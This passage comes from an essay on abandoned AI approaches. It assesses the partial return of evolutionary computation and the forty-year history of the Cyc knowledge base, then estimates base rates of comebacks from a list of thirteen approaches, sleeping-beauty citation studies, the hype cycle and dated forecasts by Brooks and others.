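The evidence better fits the alternative explanation, that neural networks made an old search method useful. AlphaEvolve's results improved with the quality of its language model, and simpler ways of using a similar model often did as well as a full evolutionary system. Evolution strategies work with 30 copies of a model that backpropagation has already trained, but they needed enormous amounts of computation when they had to do all the training. The program that found the 48-multiplication method also used gradients, because AlphaEvolve made it by modifying a standard gradient-based algorithm.

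The two returns also preserve different amounts of the original idea. Holland emphasised crossover and the survival of the fittest individuals, but the evolution strategies of 2025 have no crossover and can improve without producing a fitter individual. Such's team had already classed evolution strategies as a gradient-based method in 2017, and by that standard only the systems that evolve programs are a return of evolutionary computation.

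The grade therefore depends on what counts as a payoff:

| Definition of payoff | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The main way to train neural networks | Not achieved |
| The method of choice for a narrow job | Achieved before 2017 |
| A necessary job inside systems built on something else | Achieved by 2025, if building on earlier attempts counts as evolution |

The second row refers to CMA-ES, an evolution strategy from 2001, which Salimans and colleagues called extremely successful on problems with a small or moderate number of variables. The third row is based mainly on AlphaEvolve. The fairest overall grade for evolutionary computation is "became a component". It has not replaced backpropagation, but a critic who concluded in 2017 that it had nothing more to offer would have been wrong.

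Evolutionary computation came back because its rival succeeded and supplied what it lacked. The comeback argument describes a different kind of return, in which neural networks beat the methods that had displaced them. Someone assessing another neglected approach should therefore ask both whether it could replace today's language models and what it could do with their help.

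## Cyc, the hand-built knowledge base

Cyc is a computer system that reasons from common-sense knowledge. Its staff have been writing out this knowledge by hand in formal logic since 1984. Its founder, Douglas Lenat, expected that after about ten years it would know enough to learn the rest by reading. He worked on it until his death in 2023, with steady funding and ever faster computers, but Cyc never reached that point. Evolutionary computation became much more useful once language models supplied what it lacked. Cyc has had no similar revival, even though language models can now read, which Cyc could not do well.

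### Priming the pump

The expert systems of the early 1980s worked within one narrow field and failed badly outside it. Lenat liked to tell of a medical program that diagnosed his rusty car with measles because he had reported reddish spots. In *CYC*, the project's founding paper, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued that people cope with surprises by falling back on more general knowledge, which these programs lacked. They thought this lack also held back machine learning, because people learn something new by comparing it with what they already know, so "the more we know, the more we can learn".

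Lenat had also seen his own programs stall. In the 1970s and early 1980s he built two systems that used rules of thumb to make discoveries in mathematics and other fields. According to Yuxi Liu's *Cyc* (2025), a history of the project, both found interesting things at first and then stopped finding them. Lenat concluded that people would have to write down the missing knowledge, which he called priming the pump. He expected the system to learn by reading once it had enough hand-written knowledge, and to run its own experiments once it had caught up with human knowledge.

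In *CYC*, a later progress report, Lenat (1995) explained why the system could not start by reading. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence," "they" means the police. If "feared" is changed to "advocated," "they" means the demonstrators. Lenat argued that word statistics could not settle such questions, but that a few facts about police and demonstrators made them trivial.

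In the same article he recalled starting out with "little chance of success". A magazine profile reposted by the blog Afflictor as *It Was Just Barely Doable* reports that his early estimate was a 10 to 20 per cent chance of success after twenty years of work costing tens of millions of dollars.

### One statement and one inference

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, give "people love their children" as an example of a common-sense statement. Put into logic, it reads:

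for every *x* and *y*, if *x* is a person and *x* is a parent of *y*, then *x* loves *y*

Suppose that someone sees their daughter take her first step, and a user asks whether that person is smiling. No statement about smiling parents is needed, because six general ones are enough:

1. A daughter is one of a person's children, and people love their children, so this person loves her.
2. Anyone who sees an event knows who is doing what, so this person knows that she is walking.
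3. A first step is a significant accomplishment.
4. Finding out that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy.
5. People smile when something makes them happy, so this person is smiling.

The software reaches this answer by contradiction. It assumes that the person is not smiling and combines statements until two conflict. The chain of steps then explains the answer. Because nearly every statement in Cyc has exceptions, the result is a strong argument rather than a proof. When two arguments conflict, the software usually uses the more specific one, so a rule about gym teachers overrides a rule about teachers.

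To find such statements, Cyc's staff read ordinary text and looked for what the writer had left out. For example, a sentence might mention leading a horse into a barn while "its head" was still wet. Readers know that the head is the horse's, so a staff member would record that horses have heads and barns do not. The staff would then generalise this to "animals have heads", and add that an animal has only one head, keeps it for life and does not share it. Generalising let one rule about the biological classification of species replace about a hundred million separate statements such as "no moose is a mouse".

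### Forty years of forecasts

Lenat and his colleagues repeatedly predicted when they would finish writing the knowledge base by hand or when Cyc would begin to learn. The 1990 forecast comes from Lenat and Guha's *CYC: A Midterm Report*, and the 1995 forecast comes from Lenat's article of that year. Liu collected the other forecasts and most of the counts.

| Year | Statements written so far | What Lenat expected |
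|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Just begun | Main hand-writing stage finished by 1993, after about 150 person-years |
| 1990 | About 1 million | Project might conclude by 1995 |
| 1995 | About 1 million, re-entered in a more expressive language | Great progress in learning and reading within ten years |
| 2001 | 1.5 million | 100 million by 2007 with the public's help, and everything humanity knows by about 2011 |
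| 2015 | 15 million | Pump already 95 per cent primed |

In 2016 Lenat described Cyc as essentially done and said most of what remained to be added concerned specialist fields such as finance (MIT Technology Review, *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*). But in 2023 he and Marcus wrote that staff were still checking every statement by hand before adding it. By then the project had taken 2,000 person-years. Liu puts its size at about 30 million statements and its cost at about $200 million.

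The missed dates are less damaging to Cyc than the moving threshold for learning. Lenat wrote in 1995 that the original plan had been to write a million statements by hand, a critical mass that would make learning possible. The project had a million by then, but learning did not begin at that size, or at 15 million or 30 million. Each failure made it less likely that a critical mass existed near the sizes Lenat had in mind.

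Cyc's budget was steady but small, averaging about $5 million a year. The first decade's money came from MCC, a research consortium set up in response to Japan's computer programme. After 1995 Lenat ran the project as a company, Cycorp. Liu estimates that Cycorp got about half its income from military and intelligence agencies until 2010 and has relied on commercial work since 2016. Liu puts the cost of training a single large language model at around $100 million, half of what Cyc cost in forty years.

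### A bottleneck that stayed expensive

Cyc depended on people trained to write logic, whose time was scarce. Lenat reported in 1995 that the first million statements had taken about 100 person-years. *Cyc*, a 1990 article about the project, had estimated that the finished knowledge base would contain around 100 million statements. At the 1995 rate, that would take 10,000 person-years, or two centuries for a team of 50. The plan therefore depended on the system taking over most of the work.

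Liu's figures show how slowly the work became cheaper. A person-year cost about $100,000 throughout, so the price of a statement depended on how many each person wrote:

cost per statement = cost of a person-year ÷ statements written per person-year

From 1990 to 2010 a statement cost about $5, which works out at 20,000 statements per person-year. After 2015 it cost about $0.70, or about 143,000 per person-year. This sevenfold fall in cost may exaggerate the improvement. Liu suspects many of the later statements were customers' business rules, which are easier to write because somebody has already put them into words.

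Computing power, which had limited neural networks, improved far more. Norvig's comparison of his abandoned student project with modern machines implies a speed-up of roughly 35,000 times. Faster computers also helped Cyc draw conclusions, but only from statements that someone had already written.

Much of the improvement in Cyc's ability to draw conclusions also came from human work. General-purpose reasoning over that many statements was so slow that staff wrote more than 1,100 specialised reasoning programs, such as one that balances chemical equations. Lenat said that more than a million queries in a row had timed out when they reached the general-purpose program, and that the team had switched it off about ten years earlier.

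Lenat and Marcus report that larger teams generally produced less in total, because their work became less coherent and they had more layers of management. Cheap online labour, which had made it possible to label the ImageNet pictures, was also poorly suited to Cyc. Almost anyone can say whether a picture shows a dog, but Liu cites a finding that a trained specialist can need several minutes just to choose where in Cyc's structure a new statement belongs. Cycorp released an online game in which players judged whether statements were true, but Liu found no record of how much it collected. An MIT project, Open Mind Common Sense, gathered more than a million facts from over 15,000 volunteers by letting them write in English. This avoided the need for trained staff, but the English still had to be turned into logic.

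Cycorp's attempts to automate that job saved less labour than one might expect. In a 2006 test described by Liu, a system that searched for new statements and used Cyc to check them was right about half the time, so a person would still have to review every statement.

Labour was probably not the only obstacle. At $0.70 each, the 70 million statements still missing from the 1990 target would cost $49 million, less than Liu's figure for training one language model. If Lenat's theory was right and cost was the only obstacle, the system should have shown at least some signs of learning faster as it grew. The fall in cost after 2015 could be such a sign, but Liu points out that ordinary practice and easier material would explain it equally well.

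### The case for Cyc

Lenat's defenders can fairly say that he was right about the importance of knowledge. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agreed "wholeheartedly" with him that an AI needs a great deal of knowledge about the world. Language models support this view, since they have such knowledge and now routinely handle sentences like the one about the police and the demonstrators. But they acquired it from text, without a hand-written foundation, which contradicts Lenat's belief about how a machine could get it.

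Researchers who worked with Cyc also credit it with technical advances. The AI researcher Ken Forbus, quoted by Marcus in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, called it the first demonstration that symbolic reasoning could cover significant portions of common sense. His group has used Cyc's way of representing knowledge for decades. Ramanathan Guha, who worked on the project in its early years, told Stanford Magazine for *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* that techniques rooted in Cyc, including reasoning at scale, representing context and organising hierarchies, have affected most people's lives.

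Cyc has also had paying customers, including Goldman Sachs, which wanted to detect insider trading, and the Cleveland Clinic. Doctors at the clinic could type a request for patients with a certain infection after a certain heart procedure, and Cyc turned it into a database query. By Lenat's count, 95 per cent of the statements Cyc used to answer the clinic's queries were already in its knowledge base. If so, the general knowledge did save work on a new task, as he had predicted. But Liu argues that Cyc's known commercial uses are much like the services of larger companies such as Oracle and IBM, and found no evidence that common sense gave Cyc an advantage over them.

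That disagreement is hard to settle because Cycorp published so little. In 2015 Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, both sympathetic to symbolic AI, complained that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc. Outsiders have few ways to run one. In 2017 Cycorp stopped distributing OpenCyc, a free version with part of the knowledge base, and its version for researchers closed around 2019.

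### Joining Cyc to a language model

Lenat's last paper, written with Marcus, proposed combining Cyc with language models. Cyc could check a model's answers for falsehoods, draw further conclusions from them and explain the reasoning. It could also generate training data for language models, in the form of millions or billions of statements too obvious for anyone to write down, such as "people believe cats can breathe."

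Lenat and Marcus's most interesting proposal was to relieve Cyc's bottleneck by having a language model, instead of people, translate English into Cyc's logical language. The team asked GPT-3, a model from 2020, to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain date. The result looked impressive at first, but it had the date touching the object. To train out such mistakes, Lenat and Marcus suggested using Cyc's existing ability to turn its statements into passable English. A language model would translate that English back into logic, and Cyc's original statement would serve as the correct answer. Cyc's tens of millions of statements would provide a very large set of exercises with little human work.

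The paper gives one example of a statistical method working with Cyc. In a project for the US National Library of Medicine, statistics linked patients' genetic mutations to their diseases, but many of the links were spurious. Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain each link, for instance from a mutation through a protein to early osteoporosis. Some chains also implied another finding that researchers could check in the patients' records, such as raised vitamin D. Dividing the work this way is sensible, though the paper does not report how many links Cyc sorted correctly.

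The proposal has not made Cyc a standard part of language models. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) adopts Lenat and Marcus's list of 16 abilities that a trustworthy AI needs, but proposes a different reasoning method. It describes Cyc as proprietary and complex, and its reception outside Cycorp as "lukewarm". The case for combining Cyc with language models also rested on the failings of the models of 2023, and newer models are much better at reasoning. An auditable chain of reasoning would still be valuable in medicine or finance, but there are other ways to get one besides Cyc.

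### Symbolic methods outside Cyc

Cyc's failure to take over is not evidence against every system that uses explicit rules and logic. Proof checkers, which verify each step of a mathematical proof, are also symbolic, and researchers now use them widely with AI. A language model does the laborious part, writing the proof, and the checker finds any mistakes. The checker needs only a small set of exact rules, while Cyc needs millions of statements with exceptions. Knowledge bases with a billion simpler facts are also common in industry, according to Forbus. These successes do not support Cyc's central idea, which was that hand-written common sense would let a machine learn the rest.

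As of December 2026, Cyc's grade is "none of these". A niche, as defined here, requires that a method be the first choice for some job, and the public record does not show that Cyc is. The best case for a higher grade is its commercial work, since a company that has supported itself for three decades clearly provides something customers want. A published test in which a language model did clearly better with Cyc than with other reasoning tools would be a good reason to reconsider the grade.

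## How often abandoned approaches return

Of the five approaches covered so far, neural networks took over the field, evolutionary computation became a component of other systems, and capsule networks, spiking networks and Cyc have produced no clear benefit. These five are not a random sample, so they don't show that neglected approaches in general have a one-in-five chance of taking over, which would be encouraging. People discuss them because their stories are striking, and neural networks are included because they succeeded.

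A better estimate starts from a reference class, the set of past cases a forecaster chooses for comparison. That choice affects the base rate, so the criteria for including a case shouldn't depend on how it turned out.

### Thirteen approaches that lost favour

An approach belongs on the list if it meets two conditions:

1. A substantial group of researchers promoted it as a main route to machine intelligence, or as the best method for one of AI's central tasks.
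2. Most of the field then used other methods for that purpose for at least five years.

This includes approaches that were once dominant, such as support vector machines, and approaches that never were, such as spiking networks. Advocates can argue that either kind could come back.

Eight approaches join the original five. Reinforcement learning, support vector machines and recurrent networks have come up already. The other five are:

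- Boltzmann machines, networks of on-off nodes that learn which patterns are likely. Geoffrey Hinton helped to invent them in the 1980s.
- Bayesian networks, diagrams of causes and effects with probabilities attached.
- Fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "the water is warm" can be partly true.
- Hierarchical temporal memory, a design based on a theory of the brain's cortex and promoted by Jeff Hawkins, who had earlier created the PalmPilot.
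- The Semantic Web, a plan to label web pages in a formal language so that programs called software agents could reason about them and run errands for people.

| Approach | Setback | Position in December 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | Out of favour for most of 1969 to 2012 | Basis of nearly all prominent AI | Took over the field |
| Reinforcement learning | Worked poorly for decades | Standard way to improve language models after initial training | Became a component |
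| Recurrent networks | Lost language processing to transformers after 2017 | Recurrent layers do part of the work in some language models | Became a component |
| Evolutionary computation | Lost to backpropagation as a way to train networks | Improves programs that language models write | Became a component |
| Semantic Web | Interest faded after about 2010 | Its descendants, knowledge graphs, support search engines | Became a component |
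| Support vector machines | Lost to neural networks after 2012 | Useful on small data sets | Found a niche |
| Bayesian networks | Lost ground to other learning methods after the 1990s | Risk and diagnosis models built with experts | Found a niche |
| Fuzzy logic | Never became a general method for AI | Controllers in appliances and machinery | Found a niche |
| Boltzmann machines | Dropped once networks could train without them | Little practical use | None of these |
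| Hierarchical temporal memory | Never widely adopted | Little practical use | None of these |
| Capsule networks | Lost to convolutional networks and transformers | Small-scale research | None of these |
| Spiking networks | Never competitive on mainstream tasks | Early products and demonstrations | None of these |
| Cyc | Never began to learn by itself | Some commercial customers | None of these |

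The grades of the eight newcomers are rougher than those of the original five, and a specialist could reasonably move several of them up or down. The base rate depends heavily on how much an approach has to achieve before it counts as having returned:

| What counts as a return | Approaches | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Taking over the field | 1 of 13 | 8% |
| Taking over or becoming a component | 5 of 13 | 38% |
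| Any payoff, including a niche | 8 of 13 | 62% |

The same list can support the claim that most dismissed approaches pay off or that hardly any do, depending on how loosely one defines success. The figure based on the loosest definition is the least convincing because it includes support vector machines, Bayesian networks and fuzzy logic, which mostly stayed in use for the same tasks rather than coming back.

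The success of neural networks prompted the question, so it isn't independent evidence for the answer. Without it, the strict count is 0 of 12, but the true rate could still be above zero. If each approach had an independent 22 per cent chance of taking over, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no takeovers among twelve (0.78¹²). Twelve cases are enough to rule out a very high rate, but too few to distinguish 1 per cent from 10.

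With so few cases, changing a single grade can greatly change the rate. Reinforcement learning is an example. The technology journalist Karen Hao, in *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (2019), quoted the computer scientist Pedro Domingos as recalling that people who trained systems on labelled examples "would make fun of the reinforcement-learning people". The field's reputation improved after AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, beat professional players at the board game Go in 2015 and 2016. Reinforcement learning now works by adjusting neural networks, so the grade "became a component" seems right. Grading it as a takeover would double the strict rate to 15 per cent.

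The rate also depends on how the field is divided. Recurrent, capsule and spiking networks and Boltzmann machines are all kinds of neural network. Merging them into a single entry would leave nine approaches and raise the strict rate to 11 per cent, but that entry would count as a success even though three of the four approaches in it failed.

### The approaches nobody remembers

Any list of abandoned approaches leaves out the ones people have forgotten. Most of those probably failed, so their absence makes the base rate of comebacks look too high. This is a milder form of the survivorship bias in the comeback argument.

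*Semantic Web And Software Agents* (Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, 2025) puts 16 illustrated timelines of AI's history on a common scale, from −10 for the depth of an "AI winter" to +10 for the height of a boom. The timelines generally show 1995 to 2010 as a winter, and none of them mentions the Semantic Web or software agents as a boom. Yet a Google Scholar search in March 2025 returned 3.4 million results for "Semantic Web", compared with 4.9 million for "neural networks". These counts are crude, because a paper can match a search term but have little to do with the subject. Even so, if the standard histories can leave out a movement of roughly that size, smaller ones have probably disappeared altogether.

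Labels may be part of the explanation. Artificial intelligence had a poor reputation at the time, and Pitkäranta and Hyvönen report that Ora Lassila, one of the founders of the Semantic Web, suggested that researchers avoided the term. The standard classification of computer science also lists the Semantic Web under information systems. A historian who looked only under "artificial intelligence" could easily miss it.

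Semantic Web research led to something useful, although forgotten approaches are usually assumed to have failed. Knowledge graphs, which store facts as labelled links between things, grew out of it and are used by Google and other companies. Missing forgotten successes like this one would make an estimate of how often abandoned approaches return too low. Such successes are probably rarer than forgotten failures, since a useful method tends to have users who remember where it came from.

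Software agents also show that whether an approach has returned can depend on whether it is judged by its goal or its methods. The term appeared in 463 Google Scholar results for 1990 to 1994 and in 16,700 for 2005 to 2009. A 1996 review warned that companies which ignored agents might be committing "commercial hara-kiri", but its author conceded three years later that expectations had been too high. Programs that carry out tasks for their users are now among the most heavily promoted products in AI, but they run on language models and make little use of the formal vocabularies and message languages of the 1990s and 2000s.

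### Outcomes that are not in yet

The opposite problem is what medical statisticians call censoring. If a trial ends after five years and a patient is still alive, that patient's survival time is unknown, and counting the patient as having died at five years would make the treatment look worse than it is. Similarly, an approach that has not succeeded yet may still do so, and recording it as a failure makes the base rate look too low.

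In 2000, neural networks had only found a niche, which is a failure under the strict definition. None of the out-of-favour approaches in the table had taken over the field by then, so a strict base rate calculated that year would have been zero. It would still have been zero in 2010, two years before AlexNet.

One remedy is to count only approaches that have had as long to return as neural networks did. *Perceptrons* was published 43 years before AlexNet. By December 2026, capsule networks in their best-known form were nine years old and Cyc was 42, so the grade for capsule networks is much weaker evidence of how they will eventually turn out. But a forty-year cut-off would leave too few cases to calculate anything useful.

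The two defects bias the estimate in opposite directions, and nobody knows the size of either. If the list omits thirteen forgotten approaches that all failed, the share that took over or became components falls from 5 of 13 (38 per cent) to 5 of 26 (19 per cent). If the list is complete but two of the five approaches graded "none of these" eventually become components, the share rises to 7 of 13 (54 per cent). Both assumptions are plausible, so quoting 38 per cent without a wide range around it is too precise.

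### Papers that wake up

Research papers offer far more cases than approaches do, and librarians and physicists have studied how often neglected papers recover. A "sleeping beauty" is a paper that attracts little notice for years and then a great deal. Van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, searched for papers from 1980 onwards that had averaged at most one citation a year for their first ten years, excluding self-citations. A paper counted as awake if it averaged at least five citations a year over the next ten years.

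| Field | Barely cited for ten years | Woke up | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 1,035,533 | 389 | 1 in 2,700 |
| Engineering and computer science | 1,155,532 | 367 | 1 in 3,100 |
| Chemistry | 1,168,181 | 265 | 1 in 4,400 |

Five citations a year is a modest success. When van Raan required ten, only 41 of the physics papers qualified, and none reached fifty. About 1 in 850 physics papers that had slept for five years woke up, roughly three times the rate for those that had slept for ten. In an earlier study, he found that the chance of waking falls steeply with time for papers that are hardly ever cited, but depends less on time for those cited slightly more often. If approaches behave the same way, decades without success reduce the chance of a comeback more for a line of work that has almost stopped than for one that still has active researchers.

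Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, objected that such counts depend on arbitrary cut-offs. They proposed a score that needs none. Draw a straight line from the paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year. For each year up to the peak, measure how far the actual figure falls short of the line, divide by that year's citations (or by 1 if there were none), and add up the results. Take a paper with no citations for five years and ten in the year after that:

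| Years since publication | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the line | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Actual citations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Shortfall | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 0 |

Its score is 20. A paper whose citations rose in a straight line would score 0, and a longer period with few citations or a higher peak would raise the score.

Ke and colleagues calculated this score for 22 million papers and found that it varied smoothly, with no gap between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties. They concluded that late recognition is "far from exceptional", and that many papers became influential more than fifty years after publication. One of their most extreme cases, a 1901 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson, drew little attention for over a century.

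This conflicts with van Raan's figures less than it seems to. The vast majority of papers in the larger study still had low scores. No natural boundary separates a late success from an ordinary paper, so the rate depends on where someone sets the cutoff. The same is true of the thirteen approaches. Ke and colleagues also found that the top sleeping beauties tended to become important outside the discipline where they first appeared, which resembles the return of evolutionary computation.

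A rate of one in three thousand would be much too pessimistic for an approach. Most barely cited papers never had a following, whereas every approach in the table once had a community behind it, and an approach can recover if just one of its many papers turns out to matter. Still, judging by these figures, the base rate might be far lower if a list could include every idea ever proposed.

### Technologies after the hype

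Commercial technologies are another possible comparison. Since 1995, the market research firm Gartner has published a yearly chart that places emerging technologies on a curve called the hype cycle. The curve has five stages: a trigger, a "peak of inflated expectations", a "trough of disillusionment", a gradual recovery and a plateau of everyday use.

Using Gartner's data, The Economist estimated in 2024 that only about a fifth of technologies go through the full cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough do not rise again. If every technology that climbs out of the trough completes the cycle, these figures imply that about half of all technologies enter the trough (0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5).

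The estimate means that four in ten technologies in the trough recover, although people who quote it usually stress the six in ten that don't. That share is close to the 38 per cent of the thirteen approaches that took over or became components, but the match is probably a coincidence, given how easily the 38 per cent could change.

Other evidence on the hype cycle is mixed. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a 2020 study by Kaivo-Oja of 151 emerging technologies, most of which passed through all five stages before winning wide acceptance. This seems to contradict The Economist's finding, but if the study counted only technologies on their way to acceptance, it would provide little evidence about those that died. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) noted that researchers had had little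 success confirming the hype cycle empirically, despite its popularity with companies.

The venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed two decades of hype cycle charts because he could find nobody else who had. In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016), he compared what had happened to three technologies from the first chart. Object-oriented programming, a way of organising software, had become so common that nobody remarked on it. Emergent computing had disappeared from public view. Speech recognition had seemed almost mature in 1995 but took decades longer. According to a summary by TechRecipe, only a few of the more than 200 technologies Mullany traced had grown as the cycle predicts, including cloud computing and 3D printing. Another summary, *Worth Reading* (2020), lists among his conclusions that many technologies die, while others progress unnoticed.

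These technologies are a poor match for neglected approaches to AI. Gartner puts a technology on the chart because people are excited about it, so ideas that never had a boom don't appear. Most entries are also close to being products, while a research approach may still lack a working system. A product can fail because it costs too much or a rival sells better, even if the technology works. Reaching the plateau means finding enough customers, which is closer to filling a niche than to taking over a field. The Economist's figure of four in ten is therefore more useful as a check on blanket pessimism than as a base rate for capsule networks or Cyc.

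### Some approach, or this one

Much of the comeback argument's appeal comes from running together two claims, that some neglected approach will succeed and that a particular one will. The first can be likely while the second is very unlikely. If *n* independent approaches each have a chance *p* of success, then:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose there are fifty neglected approaches, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of success. The chance that all fifty fail is 0.98 to the power of fifty, or about 0.36, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64 per cent.

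| Number of approaches, each with a 2% chance | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 100 | 87% |

A person can therefore expect some neglected approach to surprise the field and still bet against each one. The argument is more useful to an agency that funds all fifty, and so has a good chance of backing a winner, than to the founder of a company built on one of them, who still has a 2 per cent chance.

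The calculation assumes that the approaches succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful. Several may depend on the same development, such as a new kind of chip. If all fifty succeeded or failed together, the chance of at least one success would be only 2 per cent. Competition between approaches would instead raise the chance. If only one approach can take over the field in a given period, the separate chances add up, and fifty chances of 2 per cent would make a takeover certain. A 64 per cent chance of a takeover would then imply an average chance of 1.3 per cent for each approach.

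We can check the table of outcomes with the same reasoning. If fifty neglected approaches each had an 8 per cent chance of taking over AI, which is the strict base rate, we would expect four takeovers. Only one approach in the table has come back from neglect to take over AI since 1969. Either there are far fewer than fifty serious neglected approaches or, more likely, 8 per cent is too high for a typical one.

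### Forecasts with dates on them

Few people who predict a change of approach give a deadline for it. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who spent much of his career at MIT, is an exception. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list of dated forecasts about cars, AI and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050.

Brooks predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI, "beyond deep learning", would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He said that someone was already working on it and that papers about it already existed, but he did not say what it would be. When he reviewed his predictions in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021), he saw no real candidates. In the same post, he dismissed the language model GPT-3 as an overhyped mirage whose ramblings would keep it out of any serious product.

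In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) named large language models as the next big thing he had forecast in 2018. The published work behind them was the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. He admitted that he had been lucky with the date and had not known in 2018 that language models would be the answer. By mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he treated the forecast as settled.

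Language models are a form of deep learning, and Brooks describes them in the 2026 post as built on top of deep networks. Taken literally, his forecast of a new big thing "beyond deep learning" has not come true, and it has about a year left to run. But he was predicting what people in AI would agree was the new big thing, and in 2023 most of them did agree on language models. He deserves credit for expecting a major shift within a few years and for expecting it to come from existing research.

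But even by his own scoring, the forecast gives little support to the comeback argument, because the transformer was about six months old when he made the forecast and had never been out of favour. The next big thing can be a new idea built on the dominant approach rather than a neglected one, as it was in this case.

Brooks also predicted that by 2020 the popular press would be running stories that the era of deep learning was over. Hao's January 2019 article in MIT Technology Review came close. The line under its headline originally said that the era "is coming to an end", and a later version says that it "may come to an end".

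Hao downloaded the abstracts of all 16,625 papers in the AI section of arXiv, an online research archive, up to November 2018 and tracked the words in them. Since the 1990s, words such as "logic" and "rule" had become less common and "data" and "network" more common. After 2012, neural networks were mentioned more often than rival learning methods, and mentions of reinforcement learning then rose quickly.

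None of this pointed to the end of deep learning. That inference came from a longer pattern, in which a different technique had led the field in each decade:

| Decade | Leading technique, according to Hao |
|---|---|
| Late 1950s and 1960s | Neural networks |
| 1970s | Symbolic approaches |
| 1980s | Knowledge-based systems |
| 1990s | Bayesian networks |
| 2000s | Support vector machines |
| 2010s | Neural networks |

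Domingos told Hao that the 2020s should be no different. But six decades provide only five changes of leader, and that number depends on how the approaches are labeled. Knowledge-based systems are a symbolic approach, so the 1970s and 1980s could count as a single period of symbolic leadership. If one approach has already led for two decades, a second decade for neural networks would not be remarkable. The paper counts covered only the years since 1993, so they could not test the earlier half of the pattern.

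Nearly seven years into the 2020s, neural networks are more dominant than they were when Hao wrote. In 2026, editors at the same magazine listed the ten things that mattered in AI, and TechTarget reported that they suggested large language models might be followed by more large language models. The decade has three years left, so the outcome of Hao's forecast is also still unknown, but the field would have to change very rapidly for it to come true. The article did better in identifying reinforcement learning as a rising method. Reinforcement learning gained ground by working with neural networks instead of replacing them, which a list with one winner per decade can't show.

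Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, made the opposite error. In 2007, five years before AlexNet, he mocked people outside the field who kept proposing neural networks as the revolutionary idea that would overthrow the AI establishment. He pointed out that they had been saying so for three decades and there was still no general intelligence.

Yudkowsky's defenders argue that his target was lazy thinking, and that the networks of 2007 did need faster computers and other improvements before they could succeed. He was also right that a network does not become intelligent just because it looks a little like a brain, and the records of capsule and spiking networks support him. He wrote in 2008 that neural networks had grown in power over decades of slow refinement, so he did not deny that they were useful. But he treated thirty years without general intelligence as a final result, which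 ignored censoring. This mistake would have led anyone who relied on him to give too little weight to the approach that was about to win.

It is hard to say how wrong he was because he attached no date or probability to his view. Giving neural networks a 5 per cent chance in 2007 might have been defensible, even though they later succeeded, but giving them no chance would have been a serious error. Brooks and Domingos are easier to judge because each named a period.

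Brooks has since made another forecast about neglected ideas, in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*. He expects small but influential academic projects on "neuralish" systems that go well beyond the simple artificial neuron, which dates from 1960 or earlier. He thinks there will be several candidates by 2036 but no clear winner.

His reasons are mainly economic. Training a leading language model now costs billions of dollars by his account, and the finished model needs too much memory to run on a phone or a cheap robot. A better neuron, or a better way of connecting or training neurons, could save a great deal of money. But he believes that moving from a laboratory demonstration to a system that works at scale takes much longer than people assume, and that replacing the current approach will take longer still.

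This forecast keeps the two claims separate, because Brooks expects the search for alternatives to grow but doesn't pick a favourite. Part of it is almost too safe, since spiking networks could already pass as one of the candidates and "impactful" is vague enough to cover a wide range of results. The prediction that no clear winner will emerge is riskier, because a single new kind of network that replaced today's design before 2036 would prove it wrong.

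## Whether a long delay means progress is stored up

Rodney Brooks expects any replacement for today's neural networks to take a long time to spread. Some advocates of neglected approaches instead expect the right one to improve very quickly once it gets whatever it lacks, because they think progress has been stored up over decades of neglect. Neural networks seem to support them, since they took over computer vision within a few years of AlexNet. But an approach that didn't work would also go a long time without success, and even a good approach stores up progress only under certain conditions.

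### Three conditions for an overhang

A method has an overhang if:

1. It is nearly complete, so that more of one input, such as computing power or data, would make it work.
2. That input grows for reasons unrelated to the method.
3. Nobody tests the method as the input grows.

An incomplete method can't benefit from extra input. A perceptron with a single layer of weights, for example, could not have computed "exclusive or" on any computer, however fast. If the input isn't growing, there is no more of it after the delay than before. If people keep testing the method, the gains still come, but in small steps.

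Suppose computing power is the missing input and the amount a given sum buys doubles every two years. After *t* years without a test, the next test has 2^(*t* ÷ 2) times as much computing power as the last one.

| Years between tests | Increase at each test | Tests in ten years | Total increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 times | 10 | 32 times |
| 2 | 2 times | 5 | 32 times |
| 5 | 5.7 times | 2 | 32 times |
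| 10 | 32 times | 1 | 32 times |

A 32-fold gain over ten years looks like a sudden jump if nobody tests the approach until the end. With yearly tests, the same gain appears as ten successive increases of about 41 per cent, which surprise nobody.

Performance usually rises by much less than computing power. If each doubling cuts a method's errors by a tenth, five doublings at once reduce its error rate from 30 per cent to about 18 per cent. The jump looks more dramatic when a method is useless below some threshold and valuable above it.

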